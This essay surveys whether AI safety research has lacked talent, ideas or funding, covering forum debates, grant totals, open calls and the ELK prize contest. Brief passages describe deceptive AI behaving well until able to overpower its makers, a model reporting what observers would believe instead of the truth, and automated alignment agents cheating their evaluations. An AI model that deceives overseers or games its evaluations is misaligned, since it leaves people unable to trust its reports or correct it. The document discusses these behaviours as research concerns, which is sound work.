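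Another commenter asked funders what share of their applications were clearly good enough, clearly not good enough, or uncertain because nobody had the time or expertise to judge them. Denise Melchin, who managed the EA Meta Fund, gave rough figures. Her fund, which supported work to build the movement, had received fewer applications than she expected and had time to spare. It funded about a quarter of them, and about half clearly fell short. The remaining quarter were borderline. She often investigated these further, but this only confirmed her first impression. A year later the fund still received only about 12 applications per round. She thought the area needed mentors, as well as funders who actively looked for projects. Her figures are strong evidence against a vetting shortage at her fund, but she said other areas differed.

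Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the post was partly right. Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easier grants, so each further one took more work. Sometimes the case was confusing, she didn't know the people, or the team needed advice or was aiming at the wrong goal. Often someone had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, plan the project and find colleagues. More staff who only accepted or rejected proposals would have done little to help that person. Zabel wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors. She suspected that lowering the standard would do harm, but did not explain why.

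Kulveit thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. If a project dealt partly with AI alignment, a grantmaker often had to consult a specialist, and junior specialists hesitated to endorse anything ambitious. The few people who could make the final judgement were busy with other work, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect. Another commenter objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund, and rely heavily on the quality of the founders. But a venture capitalist eventually learns from sales whether a company has succeeded, and one great success can pay for many failures. Someone who funds alignment theory may never get such a clear signal, so they have more reason to consult an expert first.

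Another commenter noted that the amount of vetting a funder needs also depends on its standards, ranging from none if it has no standards to more than it could ever do if they are impossibly high. This commenter suspected that standards were too high because funders worried about the movement's reputation. Funding a borderline project without a full investigation carries little risk if the worst outcome is wasted money, but more if a bad project can damage the field, as Zabel may have feared.

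In 2021 the writer of the original post said the problem had become more relevant because even more money was going unspent. The writer now suggested that funders start with small grants, then talk regularly with each project and decide whether to continue. RAISE, the writer's former AI safety education project, had worked this way with a backer who talked to the team for about an hour a month. The backer eventually withdrew, which persuaded the writer to close the project. Monthly calls like these take about 12 hours a year per project, so a grantmaker with 1,000 hours to spare could follow about 80 projects. This approach would make it less important to judge a project correctly at the start, but it would still take up experienced people's time.

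### Senior and junior posts

In a 2018 EA Forum comment, Gregory Lewis divided jobs at organisations concerned with the long-term future into two broad classes. For senior posts, such as leading a research group or running operations, employers wanted nearly everyone who met a very high standard. For junior posts, good candidates far outnumbered places, and still would even if a manager did nothing but train juniors, because one person cannot supervise dozens.

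The two classes differ in how much supervision each hire needs. In the invented organisation, a junior uses 300 hours of senior staff time in the first year, while an experienced manager who needs little training soon adds 300. Lewis described an imaginary 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement needs good people, gives up a promising career and applies for jobs without success. He suggested that employers describe the senior people they would hire without limit, and publish the number of applicants per place for junior jobs. He offered his distinction as a hunch, but people interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 described much the same division within AI safety.

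The complaint resurfaced in July 2025, when Siobhan Ball, in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, reported about 25 applications since January. Most of the employers had 300 to 400 candidates, and Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200. Ball argued that employers should approach known candidates before running long open hiring rounds. Others replied that hiring through networks favours people who resemble those already in them, and that a bad hire can do more harm than a long search.

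Applicant numbers overstate how many people could do the work. One commenter was sure that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications had no chance, because many people copy the same material or use automated tools. David Moss, who hires researchers, could still think of dozens or even hundreds of people he would be keen to employ, but he had much more trouble finding anyone who could develop and carry out a research strategy independently. Lewis had described a similar division seven years earlier.

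Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection, replied with data on how often employers readvertised jobs. It published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 and classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers readvertised 18 per cent of those, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. This suggests that some posts do stay hard to fill, but the comparison is partly circular because the organisation considered skill shortages when deciding which jobs were high-impact. The figures are also not direct evidence about AI safety.

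In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why organisations with money and exceptional applicants did not create more jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied, much as Todd had in 2018, that strong applicants often lacked the specific skills and background knowledge for the job, and that organisations might not have the managers to absorb more people. Nick answered that organisations should then spend money on middle managers and training, noting that technology companies had hired aggressively during the pandemic and trained people who were not a perfect fit.

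A large company already has thousands of managers and can survive more mistakes, so the comparison is not quite fair to an organisation of 20 people. But Nick's question is harder to answer in 2026 than it was in 2013. GiveWell's account explains why an organisation cannot double in size within a few months. Over 13 years, though, an analyst has time to become a manager and train several more, so a shortage that lasts this long needs further explanation. The field may have grown as fast as its managers could learn. Alex Parry, another commenter, said employers gave too much weight to experience within effective altruism and chose people with a couple of years in the movement over experienced managers from outside it. He based this on conversations with people in mid-career, who may have been influenced by their own rejections. If he was right, employers could have eased the shortage by hiring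 outside managers and teaching them the subject, although senior staff would have had to find time to do it.

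## The view that the field lacked ideas worth funding

Managers and grantmakers can use people and money well only if somebody knows which research is worth doing. Some alignment researchers thought nobody knew this. In their view, neither donations nor new staff would help much until someone found better questions to work on.

### Yudkowsky on money and missing feedback

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the bleakest version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that the field was making no real progress on its most dangerous problems and would not recognise progress if it occurred. He expected a billion dollars to produce mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress there was elsewhere.

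His main reason was a lack of feedback. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but Yudkowsky expected the first serious failure of a highly capable AI to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He thought tests on weaker systems were a poor substitute, because some dangerous behaviour might appear only once a system could overpower its makers, and a deceptive system could behave well until then. Researchers could observe what a system did but had no general way to check its goals.

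This is why he doubted that funders could pay geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on the problem. Such people usually earn their reputations in fields where it soon becomes clear who is right, and they might not do as well where it doesn't. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lay or be able to tell good alignment work from bad. He wrote that funders couldn't tell either unless he checked everything himself, which he didn't have the stamina to do. He conceded that very talented people who were genuinely interested and had done the reading, especially those in their 20s, had a better chance of contributing than a random person.

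Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for a credible promise to pay a great deal for good work after it was done. Funders would not have to predict who would succeed, though they would still need a judge who could recognise success. Much of his case rests on his own judgement of other people's research. Nobody else had written a list of problems like his, and he took this as a sign that almost nobody could. Others may have disagreed with the list or spent their time differently.

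*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) describes a milder form of the problem. According to the paper, mainstream AI research rewards good average performance and involves little independent checking. Alignment needs evidence about the worst cases, and several teams trying to break each result. Funders can pay for such teams, so money can provide some of the missing feedback, but it helps less where the only informative test would be too dangerous to run.

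### A field without agreed questions

Charlie Steiner's *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) prompted another version of the argument, although Steiner did not hold it. He thought talented people were available but the field was short of training places, research groups and vetting. He also rejected the idea that a new group needs a leader with a single vision. A single vision suits engineering, where a leader can divide the work into parts, but he thought exploratory researchers mainly needed colleagues they trusted and could learn from. He had enough untested questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to keep perhaps one other person busy.

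John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the field was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers did not yet agree on how to frame the problem or which questions to ask. If so, most of Steiner's proposals would be hard to carry out. Nobody would know what belonged in a good textbook or which skills a training programme should teach. Existing organisations could not absorb many more people because they did not understand the problem well enough to divide it up.

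This problem differs from the shortage of research leads in the invented field described earlier, where every new lead added a worthwhile project. Suppose instead that only one project in ten addresses a question that matters, and nobody can tell which. Getting one useful project now means funding all ten, which costs $6 million. Ten more leads would add a second useful project if they chose questions as well as the first ten did, but might add none if they copied whatever was popular.

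Someone also has to notice the useful results. Suppose one result in ten is useful, and the field's best judges can study ten results a year, picked at random. They will find one useful result a year on average, whether the field produces ten results or 100. Most research could be misdirected even in a healthy science, so the argument also depends on newcomers choosing badly or good results going unrecognised.

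This could still be a talent shortage by Todd's definition, because someone who could find the right questions would be worth far more than their salary. But an employer who can't recognise that ability can't advertise for it, and even after a year may not know whether a new employee has it.

### Paying for a wider search

Not knowing which direction is right can also be a reason to spend more. Another commenter on Steiner's post wanted many people to explore different approaches at once, which would not require a textbook or a senior supervisor. Each researcher might search a different body of literature for useful ideas. The field could then hold a tournament in which one player proposed a solution, a second tried to break it and a third judged the result.

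Wentworth agreed that this could work on a small scale, and probably with somewhat more money than the field was then spending. But he expected that with much more money, applicants would concentrate on looking good to grantmakers. The commenter answered that scarcity might be worse, since applicants learn from every rejection to imitate what funders seem to like. They disagreed about whether large grants or frequent rejections do more to make researchers abandon their own judgement, and neither had data.

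A writer on the EA Forum accepted that very few people could contribute usefully and concluded that funders should spend far more on finding and training them. The writer noted that basketball teams check on almost anyone over seven feet tall, and that the US government spent heavily on leading mathematicians and physicists in the twentieth century. The writer proposed "alignment megaprojects" such as a guaranteed long-term income for alignment researchers and a network of alignment-focused universities. A cheaper idea was an office to check researchers' results and put them into formal mathematics.

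A basketball scout can measure height, but Yudkowsky's point was that nobody knew what to measure in an alignment researcher. A larger search finds more of the right people only if the searchers can recognise them. The checking office addresses this problem better than the universities do, because it would help the field judge work it already has.

Some groups also had more ideas than they could test. A commenter from an academic safety lab told Steiner that such labs had no large computing clusters and hardly any research engineers, and that some projects had waited more than a year. With more money, the labs could have started those projects at once, whatever their value.

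### A contest for ideas about hidden knowledge

Funders can also try to buy ideas directly by offering prizes. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-person organisation, offered prizes for ideas on how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) explains the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences, and people watch through cameras. If a thief or the AI tampers with the cameras, the footage may show the diamond after it has gone. Because people reward the AI for answers that look right to them, they may end up with a model that reports what someone watching the cameras would believe rather than what happened.

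The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave entrants a fairly clear standard of success, which alignment research usually lacks, and they could win without solving the problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered $5,000 for any training method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already described. A method that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

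One prizewinner, Sam Marks, imagined a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. The screen goes up faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it rises between two frames and viewers can't see the trick. An honest model's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened, but a model that imitates a human viewer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Marks therefore proposed penalising models whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little.

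ARC's counterexample concerned how to measure a small change. Comparing the AI's internal states is the obvious method, but it could fail if the AI stores its knowledge as something like sentences, since adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. An honest model's answers would then change sharply when its internal state had barely changed, and the penalty could favour the dishonest model.

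The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reported 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received. The number and quality of the proposals surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected. ARC gave counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, and nobody won a $50,000 prize.

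The value of entries may have fallen as more arrived. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that ARC had received 30 proposals by mid-January and awarded $70,000 for them, an average of about $2,300. The other 167 averaged about $1,200. But later entrants had to answer any counterexamples ARC had added, and ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

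These results somewhat support the view that extra people mostly repeat the same ideas. They are weak evidence about what prizes can achieve, because the contest lasted only weeks and entrants started from ARC's own account of the problem. Karnofsky wrote that the contest's main purpose was to find researchers ARC might hire, and a newcomer who independently reaches ARC's ideas may be a good candidate.

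Prizes also needed expert judges. ARC had to make what it called fuzzy judgment calls and lacked the time to correct its mistakes. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew 40 entries in its first round and ten in its fourth. Its organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

### Whether experimental work relieves the shortage

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) predicted that researchers would align AI much as they had advanced deep learning, through experiments and rough intuitions more than sophisticated theory. Much safety work has since taken this approach. A researcher can try a method on an existing model and find out fairly soon whether it changes the model's behaviour, so newcomers get some of the feedback that Yudkowsky said the field lacked.

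Researchers have also become better at dividing up the problem. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in 2025 that people could work on many subproblems in parallel. Its method starts with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looks for claims that still need support. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team uses such arguments to produce separate questions, some for mathematical proof and others for experiments. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (2025) lists ideas the fund wants to support, and UK AISI has sorted its questions by academic discipline so that outsiders can go straight to their own subject. Wentworth had doubted in 2021 that anyone could divide the problem this way.

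A list of questions does not show which matter most. UK AISI acknowledged that because researchers struggle to identify the critical problems, they favour theoretically appealing or easily tested ones and neglect others that are important. Even a good list needs people to act on it. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* (2025) lists ways to spend large donations on AI safety, but warns that many areas are held back more by a lack of good founders or researchers.

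AI systems have also begun to supply ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described nine AI agents working in parallel on the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The agents, each with a different starting direction, improved on a method that people had tuned. In August, Anthropic reported that such agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. Their best method against deception beat ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

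Anthropic concluded from the April study that automated research was already practical where a score can measure success, and that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents could not beat by overfitting. The agents found unexpected ways to cheat. A shortage of ideas is therefore becoming much less of a limit where good scores exist, but Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can recognise progress still applies elsewhere.

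Sceptics reply that measurable work attracts funding whether or not the field needs it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compared researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob chooses an easier problem and produces modest results, so funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, even if everyone is sincere.

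Wentworth wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a new physics PhD and give them a community of their own. His model explains how a field could drift towards easy problems, but he admitted that those might still be the right ones and assumed that they mostly were not. A later reviewer of his post replied that much of this "streetlighting" was a sensible choice of problems that people could solve. Published work may also misrepresent the field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tried to include early and obscure work but mostly captured problems people could already write a paper on.

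Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that the easily understood problems may even be the wrong ones to solve. If company leaders and governments hold back an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the problems they have not noticed. Dai therefore thought the most valuable work was making obscure problems understandable, which would presumably also make them easier to fund.

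The argument depends on leaders waiting to release systems until the obvious faults are fixed. One commenter doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a scandal in which the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults does little to speed up release and makes the systems safer. Dai acknowledged a counterargument from ARC's Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some obvious problems in current models before they can tackle the obscure ones.

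Much of the dispute is about whether methods that work on today's models will work on far more capable ones. Anthropic's success on a larger model is encouraging, but Yudkowsky worried about a system able to recognise a test and deceive the people running it. Funders can pay to repeat the experiments on each new generation of models. That would reveal many failures early, though it could not rule out one that appears only after a system has become too dangerous to test.

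## The view that good AI safety work went unfunded after 2022

Repeating experiments on each new generation of AI models costs money, and in late 2022 AI safety lost one of its largest funders. Within a year, several researchers and grantmakers were arguing that the field was now short of money rather than talent, and that capable people had sound projects they could not pay for.

### The collapse of FTX and Open Philanthropy's higher bar

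FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its Future Fund had awarded about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, according to Stephen McAleese, who compiled the field's public grant records. Some of that money may never have arrived. Many organisations that received grants after 11 August had to repay them, and others left their grants unspent because they feared having to repay them.

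Open Philanthropy had nothing invested in FTX, but its assets had shrunk as the stock market fell. Open Philanthropy (2022) estimated that they were down about 40 per cent since the end of 2021. Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, later said the assets had fallen by half and had since regained half of that loss, which would leave about three-quarters of the original sum.

In November, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. The pause ended around the turn of the year, and *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (Karnofsky 2023) explained what replaced it. Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, roughly by how much good each dollar did. They sorted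 the list into tiers and worked out the cost of funding everything down to each tier. Then they compared those sums with the yearly spending that would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years.

Under the new rule, Open Philanthropy would fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40 per cent of the money it had granted in those 18 months would have met the stricter standard, and 70 per cent the looser one. Karnofsky suggested 55 per cent as a single estimate, so nearly half of that money would not have qualified, although he did not think those grants had been bad.

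He still expected total spending to stay level or rise, because so many more good projects now had no other funder. He also wrote that spending would have to roughly double to use up the capital in about 20 years. At a return of 5 per cent after inflation, the example he used, a 20-year plan takes about 8 per cent of the initial capital a year. Spending half that, 4 per cent, would have been less than the return, so the capital would have kept growing. Open Philanthropy was holding back money it could have given to researchers just below its bar, because it expected good projects to multiply faster than its capital over the next few years.

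### The case made in 2023

For years, grantmakers had told John Wentworth that they could fund everything they found promising and still have money. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Wentworth (2023) reported in July that this had changed within the past month or two. Lightspeed Grants, a new funder backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had received far more promising applications than it could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and young projects, also could not fund everything it wanted to.

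Wentworth was reporting what he had heard in conversation, and the Long-Term Future Fund was paying for his research. He did not know whether the shortage would last, since researchers might have moved into the field faster than donors. But he thought people who had held back from donating should now give, and that earning to give might become a good option again if the shortage persisted. He also thought grantmakers now had less reason to pay for recruitment and training, because they could not afford to fund the researchers already in the field.

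Commenters on Wentworth's post offered two explanations for the rise in applications. One was that alignment had become mainstream after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A commenter who had been to a conference in London was stunned by how many skilled people were moving into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The other was that FTX's money, and the promise of more, had encouraged people to start projects and join the field, and in 2023 they were competing for the funding that remained. FTX had set a low bar for funding, so some of these projects probably should not have received any. Others were good projects whose founders had previously lacked the right connections or were bad at writing proposals.

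Linch and calebp (2023) wrote in August, in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, that the Long-Term Future Fund ideally wanted to grant $1 million a month. With $200,000 for running costs, it needed $6.2 million over six months. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 per cent of the fund's money in 2022, but it no longer guaranteed a fixed sum and instead offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund had to raise the remaining $2.7 million from those donors, and on past trends it expected only about $700,000.

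One of its grantmakers, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects he had looked at, far more than the fund could afford. Another, Oliver Habryka, said that many of the strongest applications came from people who had just finished the MATS fellowship, wanted to continue their research and could not wait long for an answer. He thought the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best grants he had seen, but he was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million.

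By 13 September the fund had raised $1.1 million, which matching increased to $3.3 million. Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more. Donors had largely relieved the shortage within about two weeks, with a sum tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's budget. That suggests the problem was partly getting money to the right fund. The fund was also short of people to assess applications, and two-thirds of the new money came from the funder it was trying to depend on less.

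### Hobbhahn's case for new organisations

In September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that existing employers could not grow fast enough to use the people available. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one was for those who might need half a year and a good mentor. He had no solid method for either figure, and admitted that he was biased as the founder of a new organisation.

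Some rejected applicants could do independent research on a grant, but Hobbhahn thought few people with families or established careers would take that risk. He proposed that funders offer small groups a standard package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or up to $1.5 million for a group of five. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the groups failed, because many of their members would otherwise not have worked on AI safety.

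Hobbhahn also thought the field might need to grow tenfold every two years, or more than triple each year. He based this on speculative comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which employed about 130,000 and 400,000 people. Even much slower growth would be difficult for organisations whose senior staff have to train each recruit, so he wanted more organisations as well as larger ones.

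He answered several of the objections described earlier. A new group could begin by repeating or extending other people's work and develop its own research direction later. He thought many fairly junior people would make good mentors, and that the most experienced ones were often in comfortable jobs at frontier labs where they taught few newcomers. His answer on mentors is weaker, because inexperienced leadership harms everyone in the group, and the harm may take a year to notice.

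Hobbhahn called the field underfunded but was not sure that money was the main obstacle. He thought funders might be waiting for good proposals while potential founders hesitated to make them because they saw that money was tight. A donor could break such a stand-off by promising money in advance, even if total funding was already adequate.

### Whether a donation was now worth more than a hire

A commenter from FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, agreed with Wentworth that money was short. FAR AI would still rather hire someone who met its standard than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate to it, but by a much smaller margin than before. The commenter thought people who could earn a lot and were not especially suited to safety work might now do more good as donors.

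This comparison, like the second definition Todd discussed in 2018, depends partly on what a person could earn elsewhere. The reply is good evidence that an extra dollar had become more valuable to one organisation. It also suggests that FAR AI was still somewhat talent-constrained in Todd's original sense, since few people can donate much more than a researcher's salary.

The same commenter thought organisations could make their money last longer. Some kept cash in accounts that paid no interest when government money-market funds paid about 5 per cent, a mistake FAR AI was itself correcting. On a reserve of $2 million, the difference is about $100,000 a year. When money was plentiful, organisations had also got used to having private offices and paying suppliers' list prices.

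Other commenters disputed the diagnosis. When one asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference, they said they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away faster. Another objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants because there was less money overall. Both could be true, since a funder can have less money and also too few staff to give it away quickly.

According to figures from the same discussion, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. If a small grant takes about as much work to assess as a large one, it may be easier for an established organisation to get $1 million than for an unknown researcher to get $10,000.

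### How much funders gave each year

McAleese's count of grants for 2022 and 2023 provides a rough check on the claim that money had become scarce. He added up grants aimed at risks from advanced AI, using mostly funders' public databases, and last updated his overview in January 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the main funders, gives figures for 2025, though these are often best guesses.

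| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $73m | $46m | $400m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | none | none |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7m | $30m | $35m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5m | $4m | $3m |
| Five other funders in the bulletin | not counted | not counted | $116m |
| Total | $117m | $80m | $554m |

The total for these funders fell by almost a third between 2022 and 2023, as more people were applying. It would have fallen further if the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn, had not quadrupled its giving. The drop at Open Philanthropy may partly reflect timing, because its grants often cover several years but count entirely towards the first year's total. In 2021, for example, it gave a research centre at Berkeley $11 million to cover the next five years.

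These figures leave out the frontier labs, which pay for their own safety teams. McAleese estimated that three of them and the start-up Conjecture spent about $32 million a year on safety (range $19 million to $54 million). Much of that paid for their own staff, so it did little for independent researchers looking for grants.

Spending then recovered quickly. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical work, security and field-building more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to its own figures quoted earlier. The bulletin's $400 million is higher because it covers all public grants from two of the organisation's funds. This wider definition makes the growth since 2023 look larger in the table than it was, but is unlikely to explain a rise of this size. If the whole field was short of money, the shortage was probably worst in 2023.

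### Dependence on one funder

Todd had argued in 2015 that AI safety lacked people, but by late 2024 he was encouraging donors to fund projects that were short of money. He had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and it had stopped supporting some kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, programmes for secondary-school pupils and much of the rationality community. Many early alignment researchers had come from that community, a network of people interested in clear thinking.

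Good Ventures had said that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, so the change barely affected the total. But Todd guessed that the affected organisations could now apply for only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did.

Some groups went without this money for other reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation, and charitable foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Todd also thought Open Philanthropy was giving too little to technical nonprofits it did support, partly because it had struggled to hire grantmakers for that area.

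A field can have unspent money and underfunded projects at the same time. Suppose it has $100 million of good projects and $100 million to pay for them, but one funder controls $75 million and will not support $30 million of the projects. If the other donors spread their $25 million evenly across all the projects, the excluded ones get $7.5 million and are $22.5 million short. The remaining projects get $17.5 million from those donors and need only $52.5 million from the large funder, which is left with $22.5 million it can't spend. If the other donors gave everything to the excluded projects, the shortfall would shrink to $5 million. This is why Todd advised smaller donors to look for work that Good Ventures did not fund.

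The example assumes that all the projects are good, but a large funder may refuse some because they are weak, and the field would lose little if those ended. Still, when a field has several independent funders, they can correct some of each other's mistakes, and researchers can criticise one of them without risking all their income. Linch and calebp gave this as one reason for making the Long-Term Future Fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

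The bulletin's figures suggest that funding remained concentrated in 2025, when Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent of the total. Its own donors had become more varied, though. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that money from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled that year to over $200 million across all causes. A wider mix of donors protects grantees somewhat if one fortune shrinks, as happened in 2022, but it helps less when the same grantmakers decide where everyone's money goes. Coefficient Giving's share should fall to about 56 per cent in 2026 on the bulletin's forecasts, partly because of new wealth from AI companies.

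### Open calls since 2025

Open calls for proposals are a better test of whether money is short, because they can show whether the budget or the supply of good proposals runs out first.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already provided some evidence that the budget was the constraint. In the round that Todd worked on, it had planned to give $5 million to $15 million but gave more than $19 million because the applications were so strong. It also published a list of organisations that would have received money if it had had another $5 million or $10 million to give. Todd warned that the recommenders had spent less time on these organisations.

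Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was a much larger call, for technical safety research in 21 areas. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and said it had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand. Applicants first had to write only 300 words, which made it easy for people outside the field to apply.

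These terms imply that Open Philanthropy expected the quality of proposals, rather than a fixed budget, to limit its spending. The call closed in April. The form stayed open until July, but late applicants faced a higher bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to other stages of the work. Good proposals that arrived in May could therefore have failed because they were late, even though money was available.

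The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board judged the full proposals, and 60 received grants.

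Meanwhile, new backers added £12 million, bringing the fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its grant did not affect the selection process but increased the number of vetted, high-quality projects the fund could support. At an average of £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of the 60 projects, and the extra £12 million for about 27 more.

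The amount of money available therefore appears to have set the final cut-off, at least until the new backers joined. The arithmetic supports OpenAI's claim that its gift made a difference, though OpenAI had an interest in saying so. It is harder to tell whether the other 41 shortlisted projects also deserved grants, since the reviewers may have rejected some of them on merit. Funding them all would have cost roughly £18 million more at the same average grant size.

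Quality probably mattered more at the first stage, when the institute turned away about seven in eight applicants. It may have kept the shortlist small partly because it could advise only a limited number of teams, and a newcomer can have a good idea but write a weak first proposal. But the call attracted mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, many from outside the usual AI safety organisations, and experts thought dozens of the projects were worth funding. This counts against the older view that few people could use such grants well, although no one will know for some time what the projects achieve.

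The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), promised a second funding round that summer, but it did not take place. By August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The first round had used the whole £27 million, so a second would have needed new money. Applicants who had planned to improve their proposals and try again had to seek funding elsewhere.

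Industry ran a smaller programme, the AI Safety Fund, managed by an association of frontier labs called the Frontier Model Forum. The fund gave just over $5 million to 11 projects after calls for proposals on subjects such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That was far too little to make up for the missing second round in Britain.

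Coefficient Giving, by contrast, was spending faster than ever, committing $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It was also making decisions faster and had launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new organisations. A funder in this position has to find people who can use large sums, which is the problem Todd and MacAskill described before FTX collapsed.

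Small projects have benefited less from the recovery. According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, and it finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. The Long-Term Future Fund gave only about $3 million and has warned that payments may be late while it reorganises. Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers can decide within days, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. A researcher who needs a few months' salary may therefore still struggle to get it, even in a year when the field's largest funder expects to give away more than $1 billion.

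## How much money organisation leaders would give up for one more hire

From 2016, 80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage of people by asking leaders of effective altruist organisations how much in donations they would give up for one more hire. Typical answers were hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior hire and millions for a senior one. Many people took these figures as evidence that talent was scarcer than money, although few of the leaders worked in AI safety.

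### The surveys of 2016 to 2019

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations, including two that work on AI risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts. It asked how large a donation would make them indifferent between hiring and not hiring the last person they had taken on. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports that the 12 answers averaged $505,000, with a median of $307,000. Respondents could have taken the donation to be a single payment or a yearly one, so 80,000 Hours also divided the figures by four, the number of years people in their late 20s typically stay in a job. This put the median as low as $77,000.

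The same organisations placed themselves at 2.1 on a scale from 1 (short of talent) to 5 (short of funding). Yet their managers spent 12 per cent of their time on fundraising and only 9 per cent on hiring, which is odd if talent was scarcer than money. 80,000 Hours suggested that the organisations either were investing too little in hiring or thought the right candidates did not exist.

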